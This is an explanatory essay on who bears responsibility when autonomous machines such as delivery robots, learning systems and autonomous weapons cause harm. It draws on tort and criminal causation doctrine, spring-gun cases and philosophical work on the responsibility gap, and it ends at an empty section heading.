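# Responsibility for harm by autonomous technology: does the number of causal steps from human input matter?

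## What it means to count the steps between a person and a harm

An autonomous system is a machine that selects at least some of its actions without a person choosing each one, such as a self-driving car, a weapon that finds its own targets, or a software agent that works on a task for hours. When such a machine hurts someone, a causal chain (a sequence of events, each a cause of the next) leads back to the people who built it, deployed it, instructed it or had the job of watching it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about which of these people should be held responsible for the harm. A common view is that responsibility decreases with causal distance, meaning how far a person's act is from the harm along the chain, measured in steps, time or the number of agents between them.

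### A delivery robot and the people behind it

Suppose a customer orders dinner through an app, and a restaurant worker loads the food into a delivery robot. A parked van blocks the robot's way along the pavement, so its navigation software selects a detour that begins with reversing two metres. The robot backs into a pedestrian, who falls and breaks her wrist. A remote supervisor has a stop button for this robot and eleven others, but is looking at a different screen during the four seconds that the robot reverses.

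| Person | What the person did | Time before the injury | People who acted in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (the engineers) | Trained the navigation software | Two years | Delivery company, customer, restaurant worker, supervisor |
| Deployer (the delivery company) | Put the robots on the street, twelve to a supervisor | Three months | Customer, restaurant worker, supervisor |
| User (the customer) | Ordered dinner | 25 minutes | Restaurant worker, supervisor |
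| Operator (the remote supervisor) | Did not press stop | Four seconds | Nobody |

The customer is closer to the injury, both in time and in number of people, than the delivery company or the engineers are. Yet hardly anyone would blame the customer first, and legislators have not done so either. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, a section of the state's traffic code, requesting a delivery does not by itself make someone the operator of a delivery robot. The Washington State Legislature wrote a similar exclusion into its definition of an operator. Arizona treats the business as the operator for the purpose of applying traffic law, while in Washington the operator is the employee or agent who can control or monitor the robot.

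KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a lawsuit over a similar accident. Trudy Perez, a parking attendant who was 73 at the time, alleges that a Starship Technologies robot crossed in front of her in a university garage in 2023, then reversed and knocked her down, fracturing her spine. She is suing the company for failing to operate the robot safely.

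### Three senses of "responsible"

"The delivery company is responsible" can mean that it helped to cause the injury, that it deserves blame, or that it has to pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility requires only that someone was a cause of the outcome, not necessarily the sole or main one. Moral responsibility means being open to deserved blame or praise for the outcome. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Hart's scheme also includes role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a job. Without this category, the account would hardly include the supervisor, whose inaction matters because the job was to watch.

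On this account, causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for either blame or liability. The customer helped to cause the injury, but that alone does not make the customer blameworthy or liable. Liability can also exist without blame. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Criminal law follows moral fault more closely.

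Most philosophers require control and knowledge for blame. In Porter, Ryan and colleagues' version, the control condition is that the person could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of the harm, which someone acting under duress could not. The knowledge condition is that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists freedom to choose as a separate condition, but the content is much the same. Ignorance is not always an excuse. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that a person can deserve blame for taking too little care to find out whether an act will hurt someone.

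The customer had no say in the route and no reason to expect an injury, so neither condition holds. The supervisor had a stop button, though it is debatable whether four seconds spread over twelve screens amounts to control. The engineers are the hardest to judge. The 2018 paper distinguishes two kinds of control over a system's behaviour. Its makers control the "what" by giving the system its capabilities, and the "how" by understanding the way it gets from input to output. The engineers gave the robot the ability to reverse, but if its software learned when to reverse from recorded trips, they may be unable to explain why it reversed behind this van. Some philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that seems to call for blame although no one meets the conditions for it.

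### But-for cause and proximate cause

Courts in the Anglo-American tradition usually deal with causation in two stages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. They first apply the but-for test, which is whether the victim would have suffered the harm without the defendant's act. Any event without which the harm would not have happened is a but-for cause.

The test is broad. The customer, the delivery company and the engineers all pass it, and so do the restaurant worker, the driver who parked the van and the pedestrian who picked that street. The encyclopedia's example is the defeat of the Spanish Armada, for which timber in Scotland and the obesity of Henry VIII were probably both necessary. Whether the supervisor passes is hard to prove, because a court would have to decide whether an attentive person would have seen the pedestrian, understood the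 danger and pressed the button in time. Judges faced similar guesswork in *New York Central Railroad v. Grimstad*, where a crewman drowned without a life preserver and it was uncertain whether anyone could have thrown him one in time.

In other cases the test counts too few things as causes. If two robots had struck the pedestrian at the same moment, each hard enough to break her wrist, neither strike would have been necessary for the injury, so neither would count as a cause. Courts reject that result, so some theorists ask instead whether the act was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. Each robot's strike meets that standard.

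At the second stage, courts look for a proximate cause, meaning a but-for cause that the law treats as close enough to the harm to justify liability. There is no agreed definition of "close enough". Judges commonly say that the cause must be direct or not remote, or that the harm must have been foreseeable. They often use these phrases as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they differ in meaning. Lawyers also disagree about what kind of question proximate cause is. In *Regina v. Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds, knowing she would die without it. Some theorists treat whether he legally caused her death as a question about real causal relations. The conventional view in legal theory is that it is a question of policy or fairness that lawyers express in causal language.

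### In the loop, and who sets the goal

Engineers and lawyers describe human supervision in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the robot would wait at every kerb until the supervisor pressed "cross". A human on the loop watches and can stop the system, as in the example. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can approve or stop it. A robot can pass through all three arrangements in one trip if it needs approval to cross roads, travels under supervision on pavements and loses its connection under a bridge.

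Arizona's statute lets a company run a robot only if a human agent "is capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over it, which is close to requiring a human on the loop. This is a weaker requirement than actually paying attention, since even the supervisor with twelve screens had that capability.

The loop vocabulary leaves open who decided what the machine was trying to do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, sort cases by who sets the goal and who sets the means. A supervisor who steers the robot to a door with a joystick sets both. A customer who orders dinner to an address sets only the goal and leaves the means, including any reversing, to the software. A person sets neither when the machine generates both itself. For example, the fleet software might, with no order pending, send an idle robot to a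 street where it predicts demand, and the robot might hit someone on the way. One could fairly reply that the company did set a goal, which was to sell more deliveries. Goals come in layers, and whether a person set the goal depends on which layer one has in mind. Carro and Lagnado accordingly treat autonomy as a matter of degree.

### What counts as a step

The number of steps between the customer's tap on the screen and the broken wrist depends on how much detail an account of the same 25 minutes includes. An accurate account could have one step, in which the customer sent for a robot and the robot hit somebody. A telecommunications engineer could just as accurately list thousands, from a change of charge under the fingertip through radio signals, servers and a dispatch calculation to the current in the robot's motors.

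Philosophers of action faced a version of this difficulty when they tried to say how many things a person does at once. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who moves his arm up and down on a pump handle, thereby pumps water into a house's supply, and thereby poisons the people who live there. She thought the man performs only one action, which can be described in several ways. Donald Davidson defended the same view in "Agency", a 1971 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, a naval officer presses a button to summon a steward with a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the battleship Bismarck. The officer sank the Bismarck by doing no more than pressing a button.

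The philosopher Joel Feinberg named this elasticity the accordion effect. Fockner (2013) retells the standard example in *What is the accordion effect?*: Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. Davidson's principle is that "an agent causes what his actions cause", and he saw no clear limit to how far such descriptions can stretch. By that principle, "the customer tapped a screen" and "the customer did something that caused an injury" describe the same action, and the customer performed no intermediate actions to count.

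Alvin Goldman and Jaegwon Kim instead count a separate action for each property involved, so moving the arm, pumping and poisoning are three actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* reviews objections to both views. On Goldman and Kim's view, a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has done several pumpings. On Anscombe's and Davidson's view, moving his arm is the same action as the poisoning, but he moved his arm before he poisoned anyone, so the movement seems to have happened before itself. Defenders of each view have replies, and the dispute is still open.

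Settling it would still not produce a number of steps, because anyone can divide the events between the tap and the injury as finely as they like. Michael Thompson makes the related point that a person who pushes a stone from one place to another has also pushed it halfway, and before that a quarter of the way, and so on without end. The two metres the robot reversed can be halved in the same way.

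So the "number of steps" is undefined until someone defines a step. Courts once had a rule for fires that treated each house as a step. Under this "first house rule", a railroad whose sparks burned down a town was liable only for the houses that the sparks ignited directly, not for those that caught fire from the first ones. Courts chose the house as the unit to protect a young railroad industry from ruinous claims, a reason that had little to do with causation.

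Steps in a chain involving a machine could be counted in several units. Time and physical distance are easy to measure, but they are only proxies for the number of events. A buried bomb may explode after years, and in *People v. Botkin* the defendant's poisoned candy travelled from California to a victim across the country, with rather little happening in between. Decisions might be a better unit, since they give the customer's chain a manageable length, but then one has to say whether the robot makes any. If its software recalculates the path ten times a second and each recalculation counts as a decision, the total is back in the thousands.

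We could also count only the people in the chain. Ordinary speech gives this some support, because the accordion effect, by which we describe an act as including its consequences, tends to fail when the chain runs through a second person. Davidson noted in a footnote that if Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford on purpose, nobody concludes that Jones shot Clifford, and speakers differ over whether Jones killed him.

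### Five candidate answers

Disputes over proximate cause offer four possible explanations for why responsibility might weaken somewhere between an act and a harm. The philosophy of blame offers another, which is control.

The number of steps is the most literal measure of causal distance. Its defenders hold that causation is a matter of degree and that it "tires" as it passes through more events. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a but-for cause of much that happens today, but on this view his contribution has long since faded to nothing. If we apply this view to the robot and count each person as a step, the engineers would bear less responsibility than the customer.

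Another answer looks for a second responsible agent between the act and the harm. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their book *Causation in the Law* (1959), argued that a free, informed and voluntary human act reduces whatever came before it to background. On this view, whether the causal chain holds depends on whether it contains such an act, not on its length. Lawyers call a later act that contributes to the harm an intervening act, or a superseding act if it relieves the earlier actor of liability. In Tallinn in October 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a robot entered a crosswalk against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, which threw standing passengers down. Whether the driver's act broke the chain would depend largely on whether braking in an emergency is a free act in the required sense.

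A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the actor's place would have anticipated harm of that kind, not just harm of some sort. In a standard illustration, someone carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin. The danger is that it will explode, but the can cuts the victim's toe and the victim bleeds to death. Similarly, an engineer might well foresee that a reversing robot will knock people over, but not that soup leaking from it will short-circuit a street lamp.

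Under an old common-law maxim, no harm is too remote if the actor intended it. Suppose a customer knows about the fault in the software and orders dinner so that the robot will knock down a neighbour. The tap on the screen and every event after it are the same as before, but those who rely on intention hold this customer responsible for the injury. They still have to say how closely events must follow the plan. In another of Davidson's examples, a man causes the death he intended, but in a way he never imagined. He shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, and the noise stampedes wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

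Finally, control is the power to change what the machine does, while it is acting or beforehand through its design and the conditions of its use. The supervisor had some control for four seconds. The delivery company had no one on the street that evening, but three months earlier it could have given the supervisor six robots to watch instead of twelve.

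## Spring guns: a device that fires with nobody present

A spring gun is a loaded gun with a wire running to its trigger, so that anyone who walks into the wire fires it. In the early nineteenth century, English landowners set these guns in woods and gardens against poachers and thieves. The owner sets the gun and goes home, so when it fires, nobody is there to aim, call out a warning or decide not to shoot. This separates the owner from the harm, even though a spring gun can do only one thing and so is not an autonomous system.

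### Three shootings

The plaintiff in *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820) went into a wood in daylight to gather nuts. He knew the owner had set spring guns there, but not where. He stepped on a wire, and the gun wounded him. The Court of King's Bench ruled against him, reasoning that a person who knows about the guns and enters anyway accepts the risk.

Holbrook, the defendant in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun, with wires that crossed the paths about fifteen inches above the ground. He put up no notice and asked a man who knew about the gun to keep quiet so as not to warn off the thief. In March 1825 a neighbour's peafowl strayed into the garden. Bird, aged nineteen, offered to fetch it. He climbed the wall, called out two or three times and, when nobody answered,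 jumped down. The shot hit him around the knee.

The Court of Common Pleas decided for Bird. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in the nut-gatherer's case, distinguished the two because Bird had no notice of the gun. Justice Burrough reasoned more broadly that Holbrook would have had no right even to detain Bird had he been in the garden, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". By then, an 1827 statute, passed too late to govern Bird's injury, had made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously hurt a trespasser, except to protect a dwelling house at night. Under the statute, the owner of a wood could no longer avoid liability by posting a notice.

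*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) recounts the best-known American case. Intruders had been breaking into an empty farmhouse in Iowa for ten years. On 11 June 1967, its owners, Edward and Bertha Briney, tied a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed at stomach height, then lowered the barrel to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning of the gun. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot blew away part of his shinbone.

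Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v Briney* (1971). The court held that an owner may use a spring gun only against someone he could lawfully injure in the same way if he were present, and no one may shoot a thief merely to protect bottles in an empty house.

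### What an owner may not do through a device

Both courts asked what the owner could lawfully have done if present, and they treated the shot as the owner's own. Neither court counted it in the owner's favour that Holbrook's tulips were a mile from his house or that the Brineys had set their gun five weeks before it fired.

Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, explained why a device tends to do more than its owner could lawfully do in person. An owner who is present must usually warn an intruder before using any force. He may use only mild force against someone harmless, and deadly force only against someone who threatens death or serious injury. A spring gun cannot give a warning, adjust its force or distinguish a lawful visitor from a burglar, so an owner who installs one commits himself in advance to shooting whoever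 comes.

The owner's absence alone did not make a device objectionable. Bohlen and Burns found no English or American case in which an owner had to compensate a trespasser for injuries from barbed wire, spikes or broken glass on a wall. Like spring guns, these barriers injure people indiscriminately, but they do limited damage, and people can see them or know that they are common. But a deliberate failure to warn suggests that the owner wants to hurt intruders and not just keep them out, which fairly describes Holbrook.

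Meyerowitz describes a security robot that patrols by itself, detects objects and sends its owner alerts, and he asks whether an owner could use such a machine to injure a thief seriously. Under the Iowa rule, the answer would depend on whether the owner could lawfully do so in person. A robot that could recognise a teenager chasing a peafowl and let him pass would answer much of Bohlen and Burns's complaint, but it would not give the owner any new right to use force.

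### Chains that run through people

Courts have had more trouble when another person's act came between the defendant's act and the injury. During a fair in Somerset in 1770, Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small gunpowder firework, into a crowded market house. It landed on a gingerbread stall, and a bystander, Willis, threw it across the market to protect himself and the stall. It then landed on Ryal's stall. Ryal threw it on to save his goods, and it exploded in Scott's face and put out his eye.

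In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), a majority of the Court of Common Pleas held Shepherd liable for trespass, the form of action for direct injuries. Chief Justice De Grey thought that Willis and Ryal were not free agents, because they had acted to save themselves. Justice Blackstone agreed about the sequence of throws but dissented, because he thought Willis and Ryal were free agents who had used their own judgement, so Shepherd was not liable in trespass for the new direction they gave the squib.

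*R v Michael* (1840) involved a longer delay and a more unusual chain of events. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby, who was living with a nurse. She gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum, a solution of opium, and said that it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old child, who had no part in Michael's plan, gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder as though she had given the poison herself. Under this principle, called innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone who lacks the capacity or the knowledge to be guilty counts as having committed it personally.

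In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), by contrast, the causal chain was short. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself at once and died soon afterwards. Kennedy was convicted of manslaughter and lost two appeals, but the House of Lords then quashed the conviction. Lord Bingham reasoned that the criminal law treats informed adults of sound mind as autonomous. Bosque had freely chosen to inject himself, so Kennedy had not caused him to take the drug. Lord Bingham made exceptions for the young, for people who are not fully responsible, and for cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. These exceptions would cover the five-year-old and the two men in the market house.

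Ranking these cases by the number of people or days between the defendant and the harm would put them in the wrong order of responsibility. Kennedy went free although only one person and a few moments separated him from the injection, while Michael was guilty of murder despite being two people and several days away from the poisoning. The spring-gun cases show a similar pattern if we treat the victim as the last person in the chain. The nut-gatherer, who knew about the guns, lost, but Bird, who walked into a wire without knowing what it did, won.

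### Acts and events that break a chain

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* offers a general account of this pattern, starting from ordinary speech. When a house burns down, people say that a short circuit, a lightning strike or a dropped cigarette caused the fire. They don't name oxygen, although the fire needed it. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two principles behind such choices. We pick out whatever departed from the usual course of things (what he calls the abnormality principle), and we pick out free and deliberate human acts (the choice principle). What is abnormal depends on the setting, so in a laboratory that takes care to exclude oxygen, its presence could well be the cause of a fire.

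An act or event that can start a causal chain in this sense can also end one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who lights a fuse to blow up a prison wall, knowing that the explosion will kill the guard on the other side. He leaves, and the fuse goes out. Then a passing stranger relights it for fun, or lightning does. The guard dies just as the man foresaw, but under the usual doctrine the man has not legally caused the death, because the stranger's free choice or the freak lightning strike broke the causal chain.

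Judges often say they decide such questions by common sense. Critics think this hides the real reasons, and the legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls it an "empty slogan". Summers replies that the two principles can be stated and tested, and that psychological experiments on how people select causes support both.

The philosopher of law Michael Moore, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, lists seven conditions that a human act must meet to break the causal chain in Anglo-American law. The table shows how they apply to the three cases.

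| Condition on the later actor | Ryal, who threw the squib on | The nurse's child | Bosque, who injected himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts after the defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contributes significantly to the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a motive that the defendant did not supply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is highly culpable, usually by intending the harm, sometimes by recklessness | No | No | Doubtful |
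| Moves by will, not by reflex or in sleep | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Is free of threats, necessity and legal duty | No for De Grey, yes for Blackstone | Yes | Yes |
| Is a responsible agent, not very young, insane or very drunk | Yes | No | Yes |

The doubtful entry weakens the list. Bosque did not mean to die, and it is odd to call him highly culpable towards himself. Hart and Honoré's description of a free, deliberate and informed act fits his case better.

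### Could a machine break the chain?

Suppose an owner tells a security robot to keep people out of a warehouse, and it pushes a trespasser down a staircase. The robot acts after the owner and contributes to the injury, but so does a spring gun. The robot seems to have no motive of its own, because the owner supplied the goal of keeping people out, but a machine that generated its own goal might have one.

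The requirement of will rules out reflexes and sleepwalking. A rough counterpart for a robot would be to count a push that its planning software selected, but not a jerk of the arm from a short circuit. On that reading, the robot can meet the requirement. It also meets the requirement of acting without coercion, but perhaps too easily. If nothing matters to the robot, nobody can threaten it, so we learn little from the fact that it acts without being threatened.

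Whether the planning software can be culpable depends on what we take culpability to involve. Recklessness is a kind of fault, and only a responsible agent can be at fault. If the software predicts that a push will probably break someone's leg and selects the push anyway, that looks like recklessness, but it is recklessness only if the software is a responsible agent.

The answer therefore depends mostly on responsible agency. Like the nurse's child, a five-year-old has wants, makes plans and chooses among means, sometimes ingeniously. The law still does not treat such a child as a responsible agent, so a machine does not become one merely by choosing its own means. A common explanation is that a young child does not understand the significance of the act and cannot yet govern its conduct by that understanding. Current AI systems are an awkward case for this explanation because a language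 model can explain at length why nobody should give laudanum to a baby, which no five-year-old could do. If understanding means being able to give the reasons, the model understands more than the child.

There are two main replies. One is that stating a reason is different from being guided by it, and people disagree about how far AI systems are guided by the reasons they produce. The other concerns answerability. A responsible agent can owe compensation and be punished, but the robot owns nothing, and it is unclear what punishing it would achieve. The law could give machines assets or insurance to pay compensation, but this would not provide anyone to blame. Hart and Honoré wrote only about the acts of human beings.

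As long as machines are not responsible agents, the robot is in roughly the same position as the nurse's child, and its choice of means does not relieve the person behind it of responsibility. Not every owner is guilty, however, because Michael was a murderer only because she meant to kill, and innocent agency does not supply that intention when an owner was merely careless. The victim still has to prove carelessness or rely on a rule of strict liability. The owner might also argue that the robot's behaviour was a freak event, like the lightning at the prison wall. That argument depends on how far people can foresee what such machines do.

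### Whether causation fades with distance

Moore lists the conditions for a chain-breaking act to describe the law, but in his book *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) he denies that such acts are a real category in causation itself. He proposes to replace them, at least roughly, with degrees of causation, which weakens in proportion to the number of events it passes through. In one of his examples, a streetcar driver speeds early in his journey, so he reaches a certain spot just as a tree falls there and injures a passenger. The speeding is a but-for cause of the injury, but Moore thinks too many events lie between the two for the driver to be liable.

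In *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, Beebee (2013) objects that nobody can count events in the way this requires, because any event divides into smaller ones. She grants that we can sometimes rank causes within a single chain. If one man lures a victim into an alley and another shoots the victim, more events separate the first man from the death, however we count. But to treat cases consistently, courts would have to compare causes across different chains, which such a ranking doesn't allow. For example, they would have to decide whether the speeding was further from the passenger's injury than a shipyard's asbestos was from a worker's cancer decades later.

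Beebee also points out that the law accepts some very long causal chains. In the late 1980s the United States paid reparations for the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. A tribunal in New Zealand hears claims about the present effects of government acts as far back as 1840. She argues that no single scale could let causal influence last for 170 years in one case and run out within an hour in the streetcar case.

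Moore describes a second sense of degree, in which one cause contributes more than another acting at the same time. For example, the deeper of two stab wounds may account for more of the fatal blood loss. Beebee is more hopeful about measuring this, but finds no measure in Moore's book. Energy transfer would not work as a measure, because a hard punch transfers more energy than a gentle stab with a sharp knife. This sense of degree may well matter when a court divides damages between a robot's maker and its owner, but it does not depend on which of them is further from the injury.

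### Tracing back from the injury

How close a cause is to a harm relative to other causes could matter even if the distance can't be measured. Abrams (2023) takes this approach in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, which defends the old idea of proximate cause. One cause is closer to a harm than another if the other's influence runs through it. If someone leaves a knife on a desk and a second person uses it to stab a third, we can tell without counting steps that the stabbing is closer to the harm than leaving the knife there.

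Abrams then argues that a court should reverse the usual direction of inquiry, starting with the injury and working backwards through its causes until it reaches people who can absorb the responsibility. It should go further back only if there is a reason not to stop there. Earlier causes drop out because someone closer to the injury has already answered for it, not because their influence has faded.

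This account fits the cases above fairly well. Working back from the baby's death, a court passes a five-year-old who cannot absorb responsibility and a nurse whom Michael had deceived, and stops at Michael. Working back from Bosque's death, it stops at Bosque. With a spring gun, it passes through the mechanism to the owner. It would presumably pass through a robot too, since it would have no reason to stop at a machine that can neither pay nor deserve blame. But it is hard to say what absorbs responsibility without relying on the conditions for a free and responsible act. If the account relies on those conditions, it adds a procedure but not a new test.

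Abrams discusses a 2015 crash in which Christal McGee, driving at 107 miles per hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed her speed, hit Wentworth Maynard's car. Maynard sued Snapchat. A lower court held that McGee's reckless and criminal driving broke the causal chain. The Georgia Supreme Court disagreed in 2022 and sent the case back, because the question was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen the risk. McGee was a responsible adult and causally closer to the crash than Snapchat, but the court did not think this settled whether Snapchat was liable.

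The American legal realists, a movement of the early twentieth century, would not have expected either theory to settle such disputes. They held that judges use the term "proximate cause" for decisions they make on other grounds. In 1924, Henry Edgerton described judges as balancing social interests such as deterrence against the unfairness of surprising a defendant with liability. Some old rules look like plain policy, such as the common-law homicide rule that a death counted as the defendant's doing only if it came within a year and a day. In 2010, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many courts, largely replaced the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability".

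*Union Pump v Allbritton* (1995), which Abrams also recounts, gives the realists some support. A pump caught fire at a Texaco plant. Two hours later, with the fire out, an employee took a shortcut over a pipe rack that was still wet from the firefighting, slipped and fell. The Texas Supreme Court found the pump too remote from her injury after two hours, though a gap of five weeks had made no difference in the Iowa case. The court said openly that policy plays a part in such decisions, and it suggested two different points at which the manufacturer's liability might have ended.

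On the realist view, a court deciding who is liable for harm by a robot would consider the effects of liability. Economists who follow this view would often place liability on whoever could prevent the injury at the lowest cost, perhaps the manufacturer, wherever that party stands in the causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this will not satisfy anyone who thinks courts should punish wrongdoers and make them repair the harm they really caused. For these critics, causation has to be a fact that helps justify the verdict, which it cannot do if it is only another name for the verdict.

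### Ten steps at nine in ten

The number of causal steps may seem to matter partly because each added step can make the harm less likely. Suppose each event in a chain follows from the one before with probability 0.9. The chance that an act leads to harm through ten such steps is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. A chain with a single step of probability 0.3 is less likely to end in harm, despite being shorter. If each step has probability 0.99, even a chain of a hundred steps has about a 0.37 chance of ending in harm.

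Using probability also avoids having to decide what counts as a step. If we split a step of probability 0.9 into two smaller steps, their probabilities must multiply to 0.9 (about 0.95 each, for example), so the probability of the whole chain stays the same however finely we describe it.

Some puzzles about causal distance then seem to be about how reliably an act leads to harm. Once Katko turned the doorknob, the wire, the trigger and the cartridge were almost certain to work, so it hardly matters how many parts the mechanism had. After ten years of break-ins, someone was also likely to turn the knob, and more likely with each further night. In the streetcar case, speeding did not change the odds of harm, because a tree is about as likely to fall on a slow car as on a fast one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defendants are not liable when their act did not make the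 harm more probable, even if the harm would not have happened without it.

But in current law, distance cannot be only a sign of unreliability. Bosque had asked for the heroin and had a full syringe in his hand, so the injection was about as predictable as human acts are, yet Kennedy went free. Hart and Honoré accept this result because they hold that a free act can break the causal chain even when it was natural and probable. Michael, by contrast, was held responsible even though a poisoning by the nurse's five-year-old was an improbable route to the death she wanted. Unreliability explains a good deal about chains of mechanical and natural events, but when a chain includes human acts, courts also consider who made the choices and what those people knew and intended.

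Suppose a robot or software agent has a 0.9 chance of handling each step of a task correctly, and later steps do not repair earlier mistakes. A ten-step task then goes entirely right about 35 per cent of the time and goes wrong somewhere in the other 65 per cent. Adding steps makes some mistake more likely, even though it makes any particular accident harder to predict. A deployer who knows the error rate can calculate the chance of a mistake before switching the machine on.

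## A war crime by an autonomous weapon: the argument that nobody is responsible

A deployer can know how often a machine fails without knowing what it will do when it fails. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that because of this kind of ignorance, nobody is to blame for some of the harms that learning machines cause. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a related argument about autonomous weapons and concluded that using them would be wrong. Most later work on the responsibility gap responds to one or both of these papers.

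### How a programmer loses control

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, we hold the operator responsible, and if it has a flaw, we hold the manufacturer responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. He explains this in terms of control, which the manual transfers from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine will behave.

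Sometimes neither the operator nor the programmer has enough control to be responsible. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss. He then imagines a vehicle that steers itself, choosing its route from records of what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross. This vehicle also falls into a hole, and the operator gave no command that led to the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it collected after landing.

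Matthias goes through the main programming techniques and describes what control each one takes from the programmer.

| Technique | How it works | What the programmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | The programmer writes every instruction | Nothing, so every error is the programmer's |
| Expert system | Software draws conclusions from stored facts and rules | Control over the order of operations, though the facts and rules remain readable |
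| Neural network | Training on examples adjusts a large set of numerical weights | The ability to read what the system has learned, which only tests can reveal |
| Reinforcement learning | The system learns by trial and error while in use | A finished product to test |
| Genetic programming | Simulated evolution produces the program | Authorship of the program |
| Autonomous agent | The system acts where its maker cannot observe it | The chance to notice a fault in time |

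Much of the argument depends on reinforcement learning, because it makes errors a normal part of how a machine works. Matthias describes a ninety-storey tower whose lifts learn to wait at floor 34 during a week-long conference and then have to unlearn the habit. They can do this only by trying things out, and some of the trials will go badly. If a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and she misses an expensive meeting, the manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias does not think that statistics close the gap, because even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, there is no guarantee that the one on floor 34 will.

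He concludes that society must either give up learning machines or accept harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. He considers the first option unrealistic because simpler machines cannot do the same work.

The last two rows of the table involve causal distance. Genetic programming puts a layer of machine-written code between the programmer and the product, and an autonomous agent breaks what Matthias calls the "spatial link" between them. But neither distance excuses anyone by itself. A compiler, which translates a programmer's instructions into ones a processor can run, also adds a layer of machine-written code, yet programmers remain responsible for compiled programs because they can predict what the code will do. Holbrook was nearly a mile from his tulips when his spring gun went off, and he still had to pay. The lift, meanwhile, would be just as unpredictable if its programmer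 were standing next to it. Evolved code and distant agents are a problem because their makers cannot predict what they will do, or find out too late.

### Carelessness before the machine starts

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", though some of his critics think it is the main one. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, cites Köhler, Roughley and Sauer for the view that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Roughly, a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, while a negligent person fails to take the care a reasonable person would.

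These standards deal well with another of Matthias's examples. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. Even if nobody foresaw the galloping, it was foreseeable that a robot able to change its own gait might hit a child at home, and a maker who set no limit on its speed was careless.

The standards are less useful when everyone has taken proper care. Matthias mentions a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to avoid missing cancers, so it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people. They knew this would happen and chose it as the less dangerous error. If that choice was reasonable, they were neither reckless nor negligent, and a healthy patient frightened by a false diagnosis has nobody to blame.

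We accept outcomes like this with many medical tests. They are a problem when someone ought to be to blame, and Sparrow thinks that in war someone must be.

### Sparrow's argument

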